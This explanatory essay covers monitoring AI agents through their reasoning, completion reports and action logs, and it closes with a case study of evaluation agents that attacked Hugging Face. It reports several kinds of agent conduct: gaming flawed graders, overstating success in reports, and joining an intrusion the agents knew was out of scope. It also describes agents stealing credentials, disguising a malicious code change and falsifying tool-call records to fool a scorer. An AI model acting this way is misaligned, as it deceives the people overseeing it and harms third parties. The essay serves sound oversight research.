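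A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may still miss what it is looking for, because the model could write down the hard part of a calculation and leave out the incriminating part. Harmful actions may also require little thought. For example, a coding agent could change a test's expected value from 4 to 5 without writing anything about why. If the agent does write that the test is probably right but changing it is quicker, the supervisor is relying on the agent's habit of writing down its reasons, and further training could change that habit.

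Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two measures for tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything that person would need to reach the model's answer. The researchers have a language model rate each from 0 to 4, and only for correct answers, so that the tested model's confusion on problems it failed does not lower the ratings.

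On difficult exams and puzzles, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage. These scores suggest that the models wrote down most of the reasoning they needed, but they do not measure how much that reasoning helped a monitor. The models also had no obvious reason to leave anything out of their reasoning on these tasks.

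### How training can make reasoning less useful

Several common training methods could weaken a model's tendency to write its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues mention penalties for long reasoning, which may teach a model to skip important steps. If developers reward reasoning that looks inoffensive or follows a certain style, it could also become a less faithful account of how the model makes decisions. Even training that scores only the answers can affect the reasoning, because the same network produces both. Similarly, when Lowe and colleagues trained game-playing agents to choose good actions, the training also shaped the agents' messages.

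Anwar and colleagues saw reasoning become less useful for monitoring without any direct pressure on it. In one experiment, they gave a small Qwen model difficult maths problems and used a grader with a deliberate flaw that made it accept any negative number. After training that rewarded only the grader's approval, the model wrote what looked like a genuine attempt at the problem, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. A monitor that saw only the prompt and the reasoning became much less accurate. A monitor that knew about the flaw and could see the answers would have easily spotted the suspicious negative numbers.

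The same decline occurred when models translated mathematical statements into a formal language and could pass by writing a trivial statement. In a third experiment, on coding, the model could pass by writing code that worked only for the tests it had seen. In all three experiments, adding a reward for the monitor's approval made the monitor less accurate. A further reward for I(O;Z|X) largely prevented this, though less well for the formal statements. The table shows coverage scores, out of 4, after training with each combination of rewards.

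| Rewards | Coding | Maths | Formal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor's approval and I(O;Z\|X) | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every model, even those whose reasoning had become least useful to the monitor. In the maths experiment, coverage rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when the researchers rewarded the model for gaining the monitor's approval, even though the monitor became less accurate. A developer who tracked only these two measures would have missed the problem, so they cannot replace a direct test of what monitors detect.

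A model might also earn the reward for I(O;Z|X) by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such copying in their main experiments. They then trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a prompt explaining that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. With this prompt, 55.1% of traces contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 3.8% under the standard prompt. They consider the overall effect on the reward small, and their judge rarely found deliberate gaming. But a copied answer is redundant for anyone who can see the output, so I(O;Z|X) is a questionable target for a supervisor who already has the action log.

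New designs could reduce both the need for written reasoning and the tendency to produce it. Looped language models pass each token through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing anything. Wang and colleagues tested whether this makes their reasoning less useful to monitors. In adversarial tests, more passes lowered the monitorability score on three of eight tasks. They found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. They had only small looped models to test, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

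### Comparing one model with the next

Developers have begun to publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls the difference in performance "uplift" and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disclose it. The companies use different tasks, conditions and scores, so their figures are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman recommend that each company publish results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or the full context, broken down by type of threat.

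The separate results matter because, as Davies and Bearman point out, uplift can shrink for two reasons. In the coding example above, the uplift was 0.34. It would fall to 0.17 if less informative reasoning lowered the full-context score from 0.72 to 0.55, leaving the supervisor worse off. It would also fall to 0.17 if better monitoring raised the action-only score from 0.38 to 0.55, but the supervisor would then be no worse off.

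According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Action-only monitors scored higher on Astra, but OpenAI does not regard all of the increases as real improvements. On two sets of questions, the scores rose because Astra's final answers more often cited information that the researchers had added to influence those answers. Most of the answers in Young's study did not acknowledge such information.

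## Coding agents' completion reports compared with their action logs

A developer who leaves a coding agent to work on a task usually reads its completion report first when she returns. The action log is a fuller record, but it may run to dozens or hundreds of entries, while the report takes a few seconds to read. Whether she can rely on the report depends on what it leaves out and how often its claims are wrong. Researchers can measure this only with sessions that preserve both the report and the log.

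*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public corpus of coding-agent sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs sessions and links them to the resulting code. By September 2026, the corpus held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, so the results may not carry over to private company projects. These developers also checked the agent's work fairly often. In the Claude Code sessions, about 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

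A session can contain a plan, a log and a report. As long as the agent can't alter the log, researchers can check the plan and the report against it.

### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans, reports and logged actions in an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. Rules then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

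Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a function and run the tests. It reads two files and edits two, but never runs the tests. It then reports, "I updated the function and ran the tests." The table applies the paper's four measures to this example and gives their averages over the real sessions.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim refers to | 3 of 4 (75%) | 90.6% |
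| Recoverability | How well a reader of the report alone can list the types of action in the log, from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Divergence | Share of planned steps missing from the log, counting only steps in the planned order | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 0.36 |
| Repair | Share of the report that fits the plan, minus the share that fits the log | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.11 |

The reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. Much of the omission is due to brevity, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. The scoring also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all 12 test files" would count as one action mentioned and 11 omitted. Four claims can therefore cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The median report covered about 5%, which is close to the maximum for its length.

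Using only the last message further increases the omissions counted. The sessions averaged about seven agent responses each, and earlier responses may have described earlier work. A developer who read them all would know more than one who read only the last.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured recoverability by giving a language model only the report and asking it to list the actions the report implied. They scored each list by F1, which combines the share of the list that is correct with the share of the log that it covers. In the example, the model would list an edit and a command. Half of that list is correct and it covers a quarter of the log, so its F1 is 0.33. They describe their average of 0.20 as recovering about a fifth of the log. But if every action the model listed was correct, that score would correspond to only about 11% of the log. The model also only needed to name the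 type of each action, not the file or command involved.

Neither measure shows whether the reports left out anything important. A developer does not need to hear about many of the logged searches and file reads, but would want to know about a deleted folder. Of the logged actions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to reverse, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. The share of these that the reports mentioned would be more useful to a supervisor than the overall rate, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not give it.

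*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses SWE-chat sessions to test whether a monitor can identify consequential decisions that the user should verify, given only the agent's messages and actions from before the user objected. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session deletes saved data, despite the user's requirement to keep it.

### Reports after the agent has left its plan

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is approximate because the measure compares only types of action, so an agent that planned to run the tests but only ran a search command would count as having kept its plan. The measure also counts some steps as abandoned that were never planned, since 33 of 171 extracted steps that the researchers checked by hand were not in the agent's text.

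Divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This makes sense if agents often have good reasons to change course, such as discovering that a planned edit is unnecessary. Developers also rewrite code for reasons of taste, so later changes are only a rough sign that something was wrong. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions with later changes, a difference too small to be useful as a warning.

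Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair score was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as reports drifting back towards the plan when the agent has departed from it, as in the example, where the report claims that the planned test run took place.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so repair can't be above zero. More generally,

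repair ≤ divergence × (number of planned steps / number of claims)

With six planned steps and four claims, the highest possible repair score is 0 when divergence is 0, and 0.5 when divergence is one third. Repair can therefore rise with divergence even if the agent ignored its plan when writing the report. Controlling for the lengths of the three records, as the researchers did, does not remove this limit on the score. They could estimate its effect by pairing each plan and log with a report of similar length from another session. If the correlation were much weaker with the swapped reports, the evidence for drift would be more convincing.

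### How often the claims are wrong

The share of the log that a report covers doesn't show whether the report is accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it marked 35.3% as unsupported. They set this figure aside because the model agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a set of 99 claims (a kappa of 0.185). The model marked 67% of these claims as supported and the human coder marked 36%, so the true rate of unsupported claims is probably higher than 35.3%.

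In one hand-coded example of an unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained searches through test files and no test run. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected existing test results and workflow files.

For their main estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues manually annotated 435 usable reports from 500 randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the annotations. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

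Yang and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate for the whole corpus, because sessions without usable records were excluded and the annotators left some claims unresolved. The result also depends on what counts as an error. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues also count small errors, such as a wrong number of files, and claims that went somewhat beyond the evidence.

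### What kinds of errors agents admit

To study the errors in more detail, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They started from the annotations in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions that counts a problem only if the developer pushed back.

In one case, a user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, then told the user that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the agent looked again, it found that the routine split the database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine created nothing.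 A reader could have confirmed from the log that the agent made the edit it described, but the agent's claim about what the edit achieved was false.

The researchers sorted 339 admitted errors into four kinds. Some errors belong to more than one kind, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported that a form now had a drop-down menu, but other controls on the page still used text boxes. |
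| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new fix was running well, based on a check of the older version. |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all errors than of admitted ones, because a user who tries a feature will notice if it doesn't work but may never discover that an explanation of an old fault was wrong.

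Dealing with an admitted error took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The recorded time excludes the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, so it leaves out most of the time users spent reading and testing. But it includes time spent finishing work the agent should already have done, and an honest report that the work was incomplete would not have saved that time.

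Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages sampled from other sessions. The figures don't distinguish dissatisfaction with the false report from dissatisfaction with the broken software.

### Checking reports claim by claim

Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to automate the comparison. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the records that precede it, but not the user's later complaints. The model picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and its reasons. Its instructions draw on the four kinds of error, so it checks, for instance, whether a test result belongs to the version the agent named.

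For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers reported for 2,356 claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) |
| Simple request | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) |

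About one claim in five was unfaithful. FaithDetector caught far more of these claims than the simple request did, and raised fewer false alarms. For example, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", where more items load as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this claim and the simple request missed it. One of FaithDetector's false alarms was about a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

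The human annotations may share some of the detector's mistakes, and the comparison does not show which part of FaithDetector's procedure accounts for the difference. Still, it suggests that asking a capable model for a general opinion of a report is a poor substitute for checking each claim.

The researchers scored only claims they could confirm or refute from the records. If a reader already has those records, a report made up entirely of such claims can only save her time or attention. The claims that could add information are among those the annotators left unresolved.

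### Reports that admit failure

The benchmark paper *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the harder task of building other agents from written requirements or improving existing ones. It then compared each final report with the agent's recorded actions, the finished files and the feedback the agent had received during development.

| | Building a new agent | Improving an agent's score | Total |
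|---|---|---|---|
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 61 reports (15%) were wrong by this test, less than half the rate Yang and colleagues found. This test is more lenient, because a claim counted as wrong only if it contradicted the records, not if it merely went beyond them.

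In one contradicted report, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases. It had tested earlier versions, but the final file differed from every version it had run. In another, GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round of work, but it delivered the version from the third round, which did not contain them. The log contained the work the agent described, so a reader would also have needed to check which version the agent delivered to find the error.

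None of the 21 admissions of failure turned out to be false. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because an agent trying to complete a task has little reason to invent a failure. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, a claim of completion is harder to believe because an agent that wants approval wants the reader to believe the claim whether or not it is true.

A completion report can also match the records and still give a poor idea of how well the product works. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on cases their builders had not seen. A report of the practice score would have been accurate for all 11 agents. Wang and colleagues did not count failures on unseen cases against a report because the builder had no record of them.

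In a third set of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agents, and 13 of the 33 modified agents also reported outcomes that their own records contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all. Wang and colleagues also warn that an entry marked "completed" in such an agent's log doesn't prove that the files ended up in the right state. A log is strong evidence that a command ran, but weaker evidence of what the command achieved.

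### What people gain from reading the steps

A developer could read through the agent's steps herself instead of relying on its report. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Unlike a plain action log, this display mixes the agent's own words with direct evidence.

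In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

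The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A cited summary linked statements about the answer to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | When it was right | Overall |
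|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% |

About two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so a participant who rejected every answer would have done better than people did with the flowchart or the cited summary. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The agent may have visited sensible pages in a sensible order and still read the wrong number from them. The specification helped most, though people spent the longest on it. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

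Participants particularly valued the list of assumptions, and one praised the specification for showing what the agent could not find. An action log would show a failed search, but a reader would have to work out from the later steps that the agent had guessed the missing information.

In the third study, a new interface based on the specification helped people find errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but barely improved their accuracy (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people who had used the original display (0.85). The study had 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and checking a web search differs from checking code. Still, the studies give little reason to expect that developers would catch most false claims if they could read more of the agent's steps.

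### What evidence each kind of claim needs

A report can add information that the log does not show plainly, such as why the agent made a change, what the change achieved, and what the agent knows it has left undone. The log can support some of these claims better than others.

| Claim in the report | What the log can show | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action: "I ran the tests." | Whether the command ran, and on which files | Usually nothing |
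| Outcome: "The fix works." | Which checks the agent ran, and their results | A check of the promised behaviour, on the delivered version |
| Completeness: "I updated every form." | Which forms the agent changed | A list of all the forms |
| Purpose: "I corrected a wrong test." | The edit, and anything the agent read first | The specification that gives the right value |
| Cause: "This component caused the fault." | Which experiments the agent tried | A test that rules out other causes |
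| Known gap: "I have not tried this on the live server." | That the log contains no such trial | Confirmation that nobody tried it elsewhere |

In the opening example, where an agent changes a test's expected value from 4 to 5, the log shows the edit but not whether 5 is right. If the agent writes that section 3 of the specification requires 5, rather than only "corrected the test", the developer can look up that section in a minute. This would settle whether the edit was correct, but not whether the agent made it for that reason.

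Listing known gaps in a completion report is useful because omissions are hard to spot in an action log. A developer would have to read the whole log to discover that an agent never tested a program on the live server, but the agent can disclose this in one sentence of its report.

Claims about outcomes need the most care because they are often based on a real but narrower result. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the main program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test, its conditions, and that it had not yet tried the plugin in the real program. They also recommend that such claims include the version the agent checked.

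Training agents to write such reports would require scoring what the reports include as well as what they get wrong, because an agent penalised only for false claims could do well by reporting almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. An accurate correction would keep the valid part of the claim and identify the missing tooltip, whereas withdrawing the whole claim would hide the work the agent had completed.

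Software could do some of the checking before a developer sees the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome if the log contains no action that checks it. This would catch "all tests pass" in a session without a test run, but not the claim about the plugin, because the agent had run a test, though not with the program the plugin was for.

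## What messages, reasoning and logs each showed in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their action logs around the time of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A reviewer who checks an agent's report against its log assumes that the agent hasn't done this. The attack left three records investigators could compare: logs from the machines the agents broke into, the messages the agents sent one another, and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

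The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs do not allow a break-in through the specified vulnerability, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed other agents' activity in a shared software repository and used it as a message board.

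*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of what OpenAI calls an internal research prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

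### The attack in Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents openly discussed the attack, but they were no use to either company until someone read them. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible on 20 July, when it asked for help revoking some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

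Hugging Face later published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which is quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on a rented cloud sandbox that the agents had taken over, and matched them with logs from its own systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The daily count peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

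These logs were good evidence of what the attackers did and when, but readers could still misjudge who the attackers were and what they wanted at each stage. In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face refers to "the agent", but the transcripts came from hundreds of agents. The timeline starts on 9 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the attack itself to 11 July. On the 9th, the agents took over the sandbox to get freer internet access, which they used to research cheating. They found working Hugging Face credentials a day later. Someone with only the commands could easily read the sequence as a single planned campaign.

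### What the messages added

The board showed how the agents divided up the work. While one coordinating agent was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. On 11 July, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned newcomers to particular parts of the attack. An investigator with only the commands each agent ran would have had to guess at this structure.

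The agents could have lied in their messages without penalty, but they mostly wanted the same thing and so had little reason to. Their announcements were often informative even when an agent was unable to do what it had said it would. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its own run and promised to report the result. It never did, and within ten minutes the others had concluded that the crash was permanent and were warning everyone not to repeat the test. The agent's transcript ends right after the experiment, which is consistent with their conclusion.

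In another case, an agent's reasoning added information to its messages. The agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of completing its task. It then tried to postpone for two hours, and another agent urged it to honour its commitment. On the board it appeared to be stalling, but in its reasoning it weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the others and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm whether it ran the experiment.

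Any agent could post under any name, so a message was weak evidence of who sent it. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 had posted keys by the end of that day. The investigators could check authorship without signatures by looking for each message in the transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that sent 93 of them and the likely sender of another six.

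The agents were less honest in messages to people outside the group. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The agents had no reason to disguise the attack from one another and discussed it openly on the board.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents downloaded private datasets that might have contained solutions, which fits that explanation, but the datasets might also have contained other agents' attempts or clues to how the scorer (the software that marks the test) worked. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that an edit to one of the public accounts replaced stronger language about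 an answer key with a statement about apparent connections.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags this way, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

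This mistaken belief is the most useful information in the agents' messages and reasoning. The action logs alone would have shown agents breaking into another company, apparently to get answers they already had. The belief explains why they did this, and it appears so often in the messages and reasoning that the evidence for it does not depend on how a few quotations are interpreted.

The evidence about individual agents is weaker. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to tag every reason that 100 agents gave in their transcripts. These agents had all joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined.

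| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the tags cannot show which motive mattered more. Sol also assigned each agent a primary motive, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. If a quarter of the first group belonged in the second, the groups would be about the same size. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate because an agent might want another's transcript for reasons other than finding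 a solution.

At least one important agent only partly fits the conclusion. It was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and it then helped coordinate the attack. It wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its "exact task", and reasoned that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. Many other agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share.

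A stated reason may also accompany an action without causing it. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the agents failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which is consistent with them wanting that information. But a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and this would have reduced activity whatever their motive.

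A more direct test would be to rerun the evaluation and tell half the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags and left other companies alone, the belief about the scorer would be a cause of the attack and not just something the agents wrote about. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but only about 5% of the agents had run on it.

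There is strong evidence that concern about the scorer shaped the agents' plans, but only tentative evidence that this concern outweighed the search for solutions.

### Whether the agents knew it was out of scope

The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified vulnerability, so a reviewer could tell from the actions alone that the attack broke the rules. The reasoning showed that agents knew this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

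The investigators searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of recognition and found it often. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. The sample is too small to show what share of the 700 agents knew, but this finding is more reliable than the one about motive because it doesn't require ranking several reasons that appear together. An agent looking for an excuse would also have had more reason to write that the attack was allowed.

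Recognising the problem rarely led an agent to stop. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

A third agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account, because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had asked for permission then dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Its objection was a good guide to whether the email would be sent, but not to what else it was willing to do.

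The reasoning also helps to explain why none of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that had considered doing so, and they typically dismissed the idea because it was not their task or because they saw no way to report anything. The action logs could not have distinguished the agents that decided against alerting a human from those that never thought of it.

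### Falsified actions and candid reasoning

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result did not match what happened. The agents worked out together how to do this and shared the method on the board, hoping to convince the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around half.

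Yet the agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. A search of the transcripts found no plans to manipulate the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the models may have learned that scorers ignore it. The agents may also have inferred this from the paper about ExploitGym.

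Monitors usually catch more misbehaviour when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In this intrusion, the agents' reasoning could also expose false entries in the action log, which supervisors normally use to check what an agent says. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript recorded a different one. The agent then noted in its reasoning, with some excitement, that the falsification had worked.

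The damage to the record seems to have been small. The 7% is a share of transcripts, not of actions, and many transcripts run to millions of tokens. All the falsified calls the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. Agents also left visible traces in the transcript when they prepared a falsification. Many agents wanted to erase past actions from the record, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

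They cannot rule out subtler tampering, because successful falsification is designed to be hard to find. Their search is known to have missed at least one case, by the agent that founded the board. They argue that agents capable of perfect concealment would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it is less reassuring because they discovered the falsified calls late, after an earlier search for deception in a smaller set of transcripts had missed them.

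The candour of the reasoning may be just as fragile. If the agents left it alone because they thought no scorer would read it, a model that expected a scorer to read its reasoning might treat it as these agents treated their tool calls. Independent records of the same events offer better protection. Hugging Face could compare the sandbox's logs with its own, so an agent would have had to alter both in the same way to escape notice.

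### An AI model as the main reader

The investigators could not have read all 1,300 of these transcripts in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators spot-checked what they could. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

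Sol also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it summarised the malicious code change labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that Sol had lied, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

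If Sol judged the agents too charitably, it would have been less likely to report that they knew they were breaking the rules, so that finding probably holds. The finding that agents only rarely thought about hiding from humans is most at risk, because a charitable bias would produce the same result. The effect on the ranking of motives is harder to guess, since neither motive is obviously more flattering.

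Another developer's model could have been used to check Sol's labels. Hugging Face, for instance, used the open model GLM-5.2 to decipher much of the attackers' activity. If such a model and a human each classified the same 100 agents without seeing Sol's labels, comparing all three sets of labels would show how much the 60-to-30 split depends on who classifies the agents.

### The terms of access

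OpenAI limited the investigators to certain questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either of these activities, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

On their first visit, the investigators had about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back twice, and the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts still lack some of the agent's actions, often because the machine it was using had reset, and an unknown number end early. The investigators did not carefully examine what the agents finally submitted,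 so it is unclear how many cheated in the end.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the published report to 30 of the more than 100 verbatim reasoning excerpts in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase the others. In some paraphrases, they mark phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. The published report quotes both statements about scope described above, but only paraphrases what the agent that refused to join wrote. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

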